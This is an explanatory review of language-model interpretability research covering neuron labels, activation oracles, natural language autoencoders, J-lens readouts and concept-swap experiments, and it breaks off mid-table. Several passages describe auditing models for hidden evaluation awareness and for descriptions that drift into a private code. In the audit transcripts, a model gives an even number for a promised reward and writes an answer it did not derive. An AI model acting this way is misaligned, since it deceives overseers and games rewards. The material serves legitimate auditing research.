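A famous argument against reading concepts from neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped produce the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a misreading. He says the neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest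 of an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and came to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron incoherent.

The estimate that attracted most attention comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so they can't be compared directly to measure progress. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation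 one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a "Titanic" neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

*Media Monitor* also reports objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' internal processing that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are less contradictory than they look, because a correct label for every neuron would not explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

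In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero, which raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was fairly easy because it compared the passages with random text. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron token by token where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

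In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the sparsity result generalises. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, inneratom-ai measured what share of their neurons 23 open models needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, both well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. But the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so somebody reading the largest model has many more active neurons to examine.

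Anthropic's study approached the question from the output side. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to read the fixed vector that each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The texts that activate this neuron look like a mixture of unrelated topics, and an automated description based on such texts did not mention "John", although the neuron contributes the same thing each time. Judged by what it adds, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

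These labels inherit any faults of the J-lens, so the 1% figure is not independent support for it. The study also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally stand for related concepts. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons are therefore useful when there are no labelled examples, but a probe is the better choice when there are.

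### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers can use it to ask about a particular property, whereas the oracle lens proposes phrases without being asked a question.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers to some questions. They can get these by giving a model an instruction and recording activations later in the conversation. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to build its next reply around a logical paradox in quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from after that request and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know from the instruction that the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The oracle then has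 to generalise from such cases to questions with unknown answers, including the ones auditors care about.

Preliminary training on a simpler task helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text that preceded an activation. Oracles that began this way were often about as good as those that began as NLAs and took less computation. But after two or three million training sequences, some of them responded on one test with an attempt to recite the preceding text instead of an answer to the question.

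The oracles also made confident mistakes. Rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave an unfounded theory about memorable brand names. These mistakes arise partly because a question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" because the question makes that plausible, without reading anything from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian without prompting, and the main attraction of NLAs is that they produce such unprompted descriptions.

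### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the researchers record activations.

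Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers cut ordinary texts at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the texts and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.
2. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This is the warm start.
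3. The researchers then drop the sample descriptions. The verbalizer writes its own for a new batch of activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, with a penalty that discourages it from drifting into unreadable text.
5. In the same step, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the remaining error. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

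The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3–0.4. The finished NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6–0.8, so they leave 20–40% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could be unimportant detail, or it could include things the verbalizer can't put into words.

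### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The FVE does not depend on what the text means. If the verbalizer wrote "king" for every activation about rivers and "river" for every activation about kings, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. The error also stays the same if the verbalizer writes its descriptions in any reversible code and the reconstructor decodes them, so reconstruction alone cannot favour plain English over a private language.

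In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the warm start and the penalty to prevent this, but they think the descriptions would probably still turn into a code with enough further training.

One test for hidden codes was to alter finished descriptions and measure how much worse reconstruction became. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow over training. If the two models had been communicating through word choice or order, these changes should have lowered FVE more. Shortening the description to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction much more, but shortening also removes information.

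These tests would miss a code in which a pair of models uses particular false statements as signals, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Something like this may happen to a small extent. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. For instance, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor find activations about that dynasty.

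Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that the NLA for Opus 4.6 made about the input text, and they describe the rate of false claims as substantial. This rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. In another case, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions.

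Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. This is sensible, but they could establish these patterns only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. No one can check a claim like "the model suspects a test" this way, so errors in such claims might be rarer, or more common because nothing exposes them.

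The warm start is also a problem because the verbalizer first learns to imitate Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model might be thinking as it reads a text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text instead of conversations for this stage, hoping this would reduce speculation about an assistant's motives.

There is reasonable evidence that the descriptions carry information. On five sets of questions with known answers, NLAs for three Claude models improved during training, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one set. This NLA did best on four of the five sets, even though its FVE was lower than that of the two Haiku NLAs throughout training. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, but it is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of how informative a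 description is.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the training. On the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden objective, the output of an NLA at a layer just before the midpoint mentioned biases in the scoring system, and sometimes named the made-up study from which the model had learned about them. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only specific quirks.

This method takes a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Reading is also slow because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require five million tokens of output, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, whereas a probe or the J-lens can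 cover the whole transcript.

### Eighteen claims about six transcripts

Gurnee and colleagues compared three of these tools on the same auditing task. An automated investigator running on Claude Opus 4.6 received transcripts from that same model and had to judge 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. It could request readouts at any token position from the J-lens, an SAE or an NLA. Another model scored each judgement out of ten, half for the correct answer and half for the quality of the evidence.

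The six transcripts came from the NLA study. In the first, the model declined to commit blackmail and didn't mention that it might be in a test. In the second, it planned a rhyme, and in the third, it silently corrected a calculator that the researchers had rigged. In the fourth, it repeatedly derived the answer 24 but kept writing 48. In the fifth, it replied in Russian to an English message. In the sixth, it gave an even number when asked for an odd one, after the system prompt had offered a reward for even numbers.

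The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on the first four transcripts, and overall it did modestly better than the SAE. This is a good result for such a cheap tool. It fell short on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Even number for a reward | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Reply in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

One claim in the reward case was about whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected an evaluation. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which supported only a tentative conclusion. An NLA can produce a sentence describing such a suspicion, so the investigator does not have to infer it from a list of words.

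In the Russian case, one claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words that early, and the investigator answered "no".

Gurnee and colleagues point out that the comparison is seriously flawed because the correct answers came from the NLA study. If one of those answers was an error produced by the NLA, an investigator using the same NLA would probably repeat it and score full marks, while one using a more accurate tool would lose marks. The near-perfect NLA scores therefore show mainly that the investigator could recover the NLA study's conclusions.

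But other evidence supports the NLA on the Russian transcript. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word was not the cause. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in their original languages. The J-lens therefore probably missed something real. There is less outside evidence that the model suspected an evaluation in the reward case.

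The test also put the J-lens at a disadvantage because, to match the NLA, the investigator saw J-lens readouts only from layer 71 and could not check whether a word recurred in other layers. With six transcripts and these scoring rules, the results probably show only that a J-lens can support an automated audit, not how it ranks against other methods.

A larger comparison tested only whether the J-lens and the NLA agree about evaluation awareness. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. Gurnee and colleagues scored a sample of these positions by how highly the J-lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. A flagged position outscored an unflagged one about 85% of the time, which is substantial agreement between two quite different methods. But if the sample is representative, about 14,000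 unflagged positions would outscore a typical flagged one, so using the J-lens score instead of the NLA to flag test awareness would produce a great many false positives. Some of those might be real cases that the NLA missed.

### What outsiders can use

Anthropic has released the training code for NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser demonstration. For the open models, half of the activations in the reinforcement learning stage came from conversations, whereas the Claude NLAs were trained mostly on ordinary text. Differences between the two groups' readouts may therefore come from the training data rather than from the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA transfers well to fine-tuned versions of its original model, though they did not study this carefully. If so, a researcher could use a released NLA on a modified open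 model without training a new one.

The J-lens is easier to run. Its code and a demonstration are public, and Neuronpedia's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has ready-made lens files for open models. Elie's *J-space, open models* links to these files and presents six J-lens experiments on open models. Elie is not a specialist and left nearly all of the work to an AI agent, so the findings need checking. Still, the experiments suggest that someone with access to a computing cluster no longer needs much expertise to try the method.

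## Changing a concept and watching the output

To test whether a model uses a concept that appears in a readout, researchers edit the activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unedited run. Readouts from the J-lens still need this test, even though its directions are derived from causes and effects inside the model. *J-Space* points out that those effects are averaged over many texts, so they don't show what a direction does in a particular prompt.

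### Steering, ablation and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v to an activation h:

h + αv

The researcher chooses the number α. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever amount of the direction the activation already has:

h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

The subtracted term is the projection of h onto v. Afterwards, the activation has no component along v.

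A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. The researcher makes the two directions the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t], where s is the source concept and t is the target that will replace it. The swap is then

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c is the pair of amounts, and σ exchanges the two entries of c.

Suppose "spider" is v_s = (1, 0, 0), "ant" is v_t = (0, 1, 0), and the activation is h = (3, 0.5, 2). The amounts are c = (3, 0.5), and exchanging them gives (0.5, 3), a change of (−2.5, 2.5). Multiplying this change by V gives (−2.5, 2.5, 0), so the new activation is (0.5, 3, 2). The third number, which represents everything else in the activation, stays at 2.

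| Edit | Activation |
|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5, 2) |
| Steering towards "ant" with α = 2.5 | (3, 3, 2) |
| Ablating "spider" | (0, 0.5, 2) |
| Swapping "spider" and "ant" | (0.5, 3, 2) |
| The same swap at double strength | (−2, 5.5, 2) |

Steering adds a second animal concept without removing the first, so the model represents both strongly. Ablation removes the first concept and leaves almost no representation of any animal. The swap replaces the first concept with the second, at the strength the first had.

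Multiplying out the formula shows that the swap adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s) to the activation. The swap therefore steers the activation along the difference between the two directions, with a strength that depends on the activation itself. If "spider" is barely present, the swap changes almost nothing.

### Why overlapping directions need the pseudoinverse

In the example, the two directions are perpendicular, so a researcher could find the amount of each concept by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Real concept directions overlap, which makes this method inaccurate. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 0), which is three units of "spider" and no "ant". The calculation for "ant" gives 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 instead of 0, because the two directions are similar.

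Swapping 3 and 1.8 would give an activation of (2.52, 0.96), which is 1.8 units of "spider" and 1.2 of "ant", so the edit would leave more spider than ant. The pseudoinverse instead finds the two amounts that best reconstruct the activation, here 3 and 0. Swapping those gives the intended three units of "ant", or (1.8, 2.4). In a real model with thousands of dimensions, two directions can reconstruct only a small part of an activation, and the swap doesn't change the part perpendicular to both.

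### Replacing a step in the model's reasoning

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts at every token position and across a band of layers. In the simplest case, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

Another experiment concerned planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model has written any of it. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had affected the words leading up to it.

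In a third case, the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). The English words "big" and "bigger" appear in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), so the model seems to do at least some of this work in a form that the two languages share.

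The researchers also tested a simple decision. The model saw a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two versions, the choice flipped in both. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes this case as particularly convincing. A model that was only predicting the next token would have no obvious reason to represent a strategy at a full stop.

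To test this beyond individual examples, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates and replaced each intermediate with another chosen at random from the same category. They counted a success only when the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Opus 4.5 | 70% |

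This is a strict criterion, because a disturbance that merely confused the model would rarely make it rank first the specific wrong answer that matches the edited concept. The success rates are therefore good evidence that later layers can take the edited concept as an input. They are weaker evidence of a difference between models, because with 50 prompts each, the 16-point gap is less than twice its standard error if one treats the three sets of results as independent.

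The J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens in such swaps on all three models, but concepts with longer names need another tool. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the template lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names, "tch" and "beeth", did not.

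### One swap for many questions

If many parts of the model can read the concept "France", the same edit to that concept should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" inside the model as it processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent, although every prompt still contained the word "France". The researchers used the same edit for every question, so the three results are hard to explain as separate accidents.

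The systematic version covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four possible subjects. Four subjects give 12 ordered pairs, so each of the 16 questions had 12 swaps, for a total of 192 trials. After the swap, the expected answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), rising to 101 (53%) at double strength.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials with months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, often with the expected new answer ranked lower among its possible answers.

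Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly active in the unedited run, as measured by the similarity between the activation and the concept's direction. Countries scored highest on this measure and number words lowest. Part of the relationship is automatic, because the size of the edit depends on how active the original concept is, but this doesn't explain why number words are so weakly active. The researchers suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

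Swapping numbers can sometimes change the output, however. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the computed values 21 and 42 changed Sonnet 4.5's answer. Swapping the given numbers 4 and 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping the 7 had a partial effect. Perhaps numbers written in the prompt can pass directly into arithmetic, while results the model has to keep for a later step appear in the J-space, but one arithmetic problem is not enough to establish this.

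### Whether the swap brings in the answer

A swap could also work because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction with the one for "6". Exchanging the animals would then exchange the answers directly, and the result would not be evidence of an intermediate step.

To test whether the intermediate swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which presumably means 17% of the model's depth, since the paper numbers layers as percentages. The result fits a model that first settles on "spider" and then looks up how many legs it has. The comparison included only trials in which the swap had succeeded.

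The reviewer considers a subtler version of the objection. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" to get Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. "France" and "Paris" would both contain Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well. In Anthropic's results, swapping the intermediate concept (France) was much more effective in the relevant layers than swapping the answer (Paris), which counts against this explanation. But when the reviewer reproduced the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. Some questions that seem to require two steps may therefore need only one, and an average over 50 prompts would not show which.

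The arithmetic problem is a sharper test. Its intermediate values are 21 and 42, and its answer is 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with the same 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect depended on which step received the new value, which suggests that the direction for 63 did not itself contain an answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also changed the answer to 70, in this case 21 × 3 + 7.

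### How an edit can work through an unused route

Even a swap that passes these tests shows only what happens when someone changes the activation. The usual, stronger conclusion is that the model relies on the concept when nobody interferes. Critics have questioned that inference since before the J-lens existed, mostly when discussing a related method, activation patching.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, stores an activation, and inserts it into a run on another prompt. If "The Colosseum is in" now leads to "Paris", because the inserted activation came from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it presumably carried the relevant fact. A narrower version copies only the amount along one direction v of length 1:

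h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Here h_A is the activation from the first prompt, and h_B is the activation the researcher edits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this version can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It first computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then calculates

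output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

A run with input 1 has hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and a run with input 5 has (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the input-5 run into the input-1 run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch writes part of the difference in the first number into the second, which the network never otherwise uses. Someone looking only at the output could not tell the two patches apart.

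Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to supply "Mary" after reading sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The researchers searched for directions that carry the order of the two names, one inside an MLP block and one in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights ignore and repeated the patch.

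| Direction | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, whole direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value of 100% in the middle column means the model no longer prefers either name on average. As in the toy network, most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that should have had none. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect. Replacing the MLP block's entire activation did not weaken the preference, which also suggests the block plays little part in the task. MLP blocks are particularly prone to this problem because they compress many numbers into fewer. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 numbers become 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the block's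 output.

The same mechanism could explain why editing a fact in a model's weights works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as earlier researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit can succeed by creating a new route through a layer, so its success does not show where the fact was stored.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the method Makelov and colleagues had used to find these directions, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions are common but regard them as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights remove, so even a good direction will usually include a part that has no effect.

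They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They argue that an edit that flips 4% of answers has failed to find anything, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the preference measure can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three such effects together could flip it. Both points are reasonable, but the 4% figure makes the MLP result a weak example of a convincing illusion.

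Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test itself is less successful. They apply the test to the toy network's third number, the only one that carries the input to the output, and find that removing the ignored part reduces the output from 5 to 1.8. The test would therefore reject the right answer. But they don't restore the shortened direction's length to 1, as the patching formula requires. They say in a footnote that doing so would widen the gap, but it actually returns the output to 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the three numbers can exchange the roles of the two directions.

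Wu and colleagues' most useful criticism is of an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on new ones.

### Dormant routes and the J-lens

J-lens swaps do fairly well by these standards. They take place in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. The directions come from a thousand unrelated texts and were not optimised to change a particular answer, such as how many legs a spider has. A single France-to-China edit also leads the model to answer several different questions correctly for China, which a direction that forces a single answer could not do.

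J-lens vectors are still a concern because they are built from derivatives. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes a J-lens vector as the direction that most strongly promotes its token, which may not be the direction along which the model writes the concept. In the toy network, the derivatives of the output are (0, 2, 1), which point mainly along the dormant second number. Patching along that direction from the run with input 5 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Of the 4-point rise in output, 3.2 comes through the second number, which the network never uses. Removing the ignored part of the direction would not expose this, because the direction has no ignored part.

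Real models seem to behave better than this example. Makelov and colleagues also tried a direction built from derivatives in GPT-2's residual stream. It flipped 45.1% of answers, and they concluded that it represented the order of the names faithfully. Gurnee and colleagues edited Opus 4.5's activations on the arithmetic problem without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that shared an intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages at one layer. Replacing the first intermediate value worked around layer 71, the second around layer 79, and the answer only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three values emerging at the same depths. This is probably the best evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses, since the averages reflect how activations vary. But the evidence covers only one kind of problem, and nobody has shown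 the same for every concept in the swap experiments.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

A swap changes an activation along two directions and leaves the rest unchanged. J-lens directions account for at most a tenth of an activation's variance, so after "ant" replaces "spider", the activation probably still carries a lot of other information about spiders. No ordinary text would produce that mixture, and later layers might respond to it in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

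The coherent outputs are good evidence that the edits don't simply break the model. A broken model would be unlikely to answer "Beijing" to one question and "Asia" to another. But the outputs don't show how much later layers normally depend on the edited part rather than on everything around it. Finding that out requires dividing a concept's representation and editing each part separately, which Gurnee and colleagues also did.

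Stronger edits can leave the model in a less natural state. At double strength, the toy swap left it with −2 units of "spider", which nothing in the original activation would lead us to expect. The 25 extra successes at double strength in the France-to-China experiment are therefore weaker evidence about normal use than the first 76. The reviewer's reason for allowing stronger edits anyway is that J-lens vectors match the model's concepts only approximately, so a normal swap may move only part of a concept. But a stronger edit also magnifies the error in the vector, which is why the reviewer expects inaccuracies to matter more for interventions than for reading. Gurnee and colleagues report the results at both strengths, so readers can compare them.

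### Compensation by later layers

An edit can also have too little effect. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 research by McGrath and colleagues, who found that some parts of a language model are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another part. The output may then stay the same even though the model had been using the disabled part to produce it.

Later layers can partly repair a swap, which makes failed edits hard to interpret. Swaps with number words never succeeded, for example, but this doesn't show that the model ignores its representation of the number. If the answer changes despite partial repair, the concept probably matters at least as much as the result suggests. Gurnee and colleagues reduce the opportunity for repair by repeating the swap across a band of layers, but this also makes the run depart further from normal, so researchers have to balance the two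 problems.

### Selected examples and long answers

The researchers chose to publish the couplet, the Chinese antonym and the choice between A and B, so these cases are poor evidence of how often swaps work. The sets of 50 prompts and 192 trials are much better evidence, because the researchers report the failures and chose the replacements in the 50 prompts at random. But as in the tests of the readouts, they knew beforehand which word to look for, so a 70% success rate is not an estimate of how often an unexpected word in a long transcript would matter.

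An edit's effect is also harder to interpret when the output is long. Most of the swaps in this section change one predicted token, which the model produces directly from the edited activations. When a model writes several paragraphs, an edit can make it avoid a word early on, and the missing word can then affect everything that follows. The reviewer raises this problem for experiments that remove a model's recognition that it is being tested, where behaviour may change partly because of what the model no longer writes down.

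## Which computations use the readable concepts

A swap shows that later layers can use what a researcher writes along a J-lens direction. But a model usually represents a concept along other directions too, which the swap leaves unchanged. To find out which directions matter, researchers test whether the J-space mediates the concept's effect on the answer, meaning that the effect passes through the J-space part of the activation.

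Saying that the J-space mediates an effect is a stronger claim than saying that it contains a concept. If "China" appears in a readout while a model answers a question about China's currency, the J-space contains the concept, but the model could still be using a copy elsewhere in the activation to produce the answer. If the J-space mediates the effect, changing the J-space copy should change the answer, and changing the other copy while holding the J-space copy fixed should not.

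### The J-space's share of an activation

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 J-lens vectors, the typical number active, and compared the result with a reconstruction from the same number of random directions. In the workspace layers, the J-lens vectors explained more of the variance than the random directions, but never by more than 10 percentage points.

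Single concepts gave similar results. The researchers built a vector for each concept by prompting the model with "Tell me about" and the concept's name, recording the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

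### Swapping each part separately

In one test, the model selected an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the item for another using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder, and scaled both edits to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder. When they edited the remainder while holding the relevant J-space amounts at their values from the unedited run, the rate fell from 5% to zero.

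This result is not very surprising, because the J-lens was designed to capture the naming of concepts. A test on 90 two-hop prompts is more informative, because there the model has to use the concept without saying it. For each unstated intermediate, such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts with different clues to it and different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediates to get a probe that did not depend on the J-lens. The J-space part of the probe, now built from up to 25 vectors, explained roughly 10–15% of its variance. The researchers then swapped one intermediate for another in several ways.

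| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The rest of the probes | 28% |
| The rest of the probes, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The gap between 61% and 28% is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder has most of its effect through the J-space. After an edit outside the J-space, later layers seem to work out the new concept again and write it into the J-space, and the model uses it there to produce the answer. If the researchers prevent this, the edit rarely works.

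However, the 6% may understate the importance of the remainder. Holding the J-space part fixed keeps the original concept there at full strength, so the activation contains "France" in one part and "China" in the other. The result shows that the J-space part usually determines the output when the two conflict. It is weaker evidence about what the remainder could do if the J-space contained neither country.

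### How a small part can have a large effect

Variance measures how large a component is, but its effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose an activation varies by 9 units along one direction and by 3 along a perpendicular one. The second direction has 3² / (9² + 3²), or 10%, of the variance. If later layers multiply the first amount by 0.1 and the second by 2, the contributions to the output are 0.9 and 6, so the second direction supplies 87% of the effect.

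Squaring also makes the J-space part look smaller than it is, because a component with 10% of the variance has about 32% of the activation's length. Much of the remainder is presumably about things like grammar and position in the text, which aren't needed to answer a question about a country's currency.

Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. They fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced up to roughly ten times as much output as random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write along produced about as much as random ones.

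Some of this follows from how the researchers built the lens, since they chose each direction for its average effect on the model producing the corresponding word. That does not guarantee that the "China" direction will also control an answer about currency, so the 61% is a real finding.

### A language label that only some tasks use

The split test concerns tasks that require an unstated step. To find tasks that don't depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a short passage whose language was obvious but never named, and set several tasks that all depended on the language. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for the true language and another one, at the positions of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

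| Task | Unedited | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
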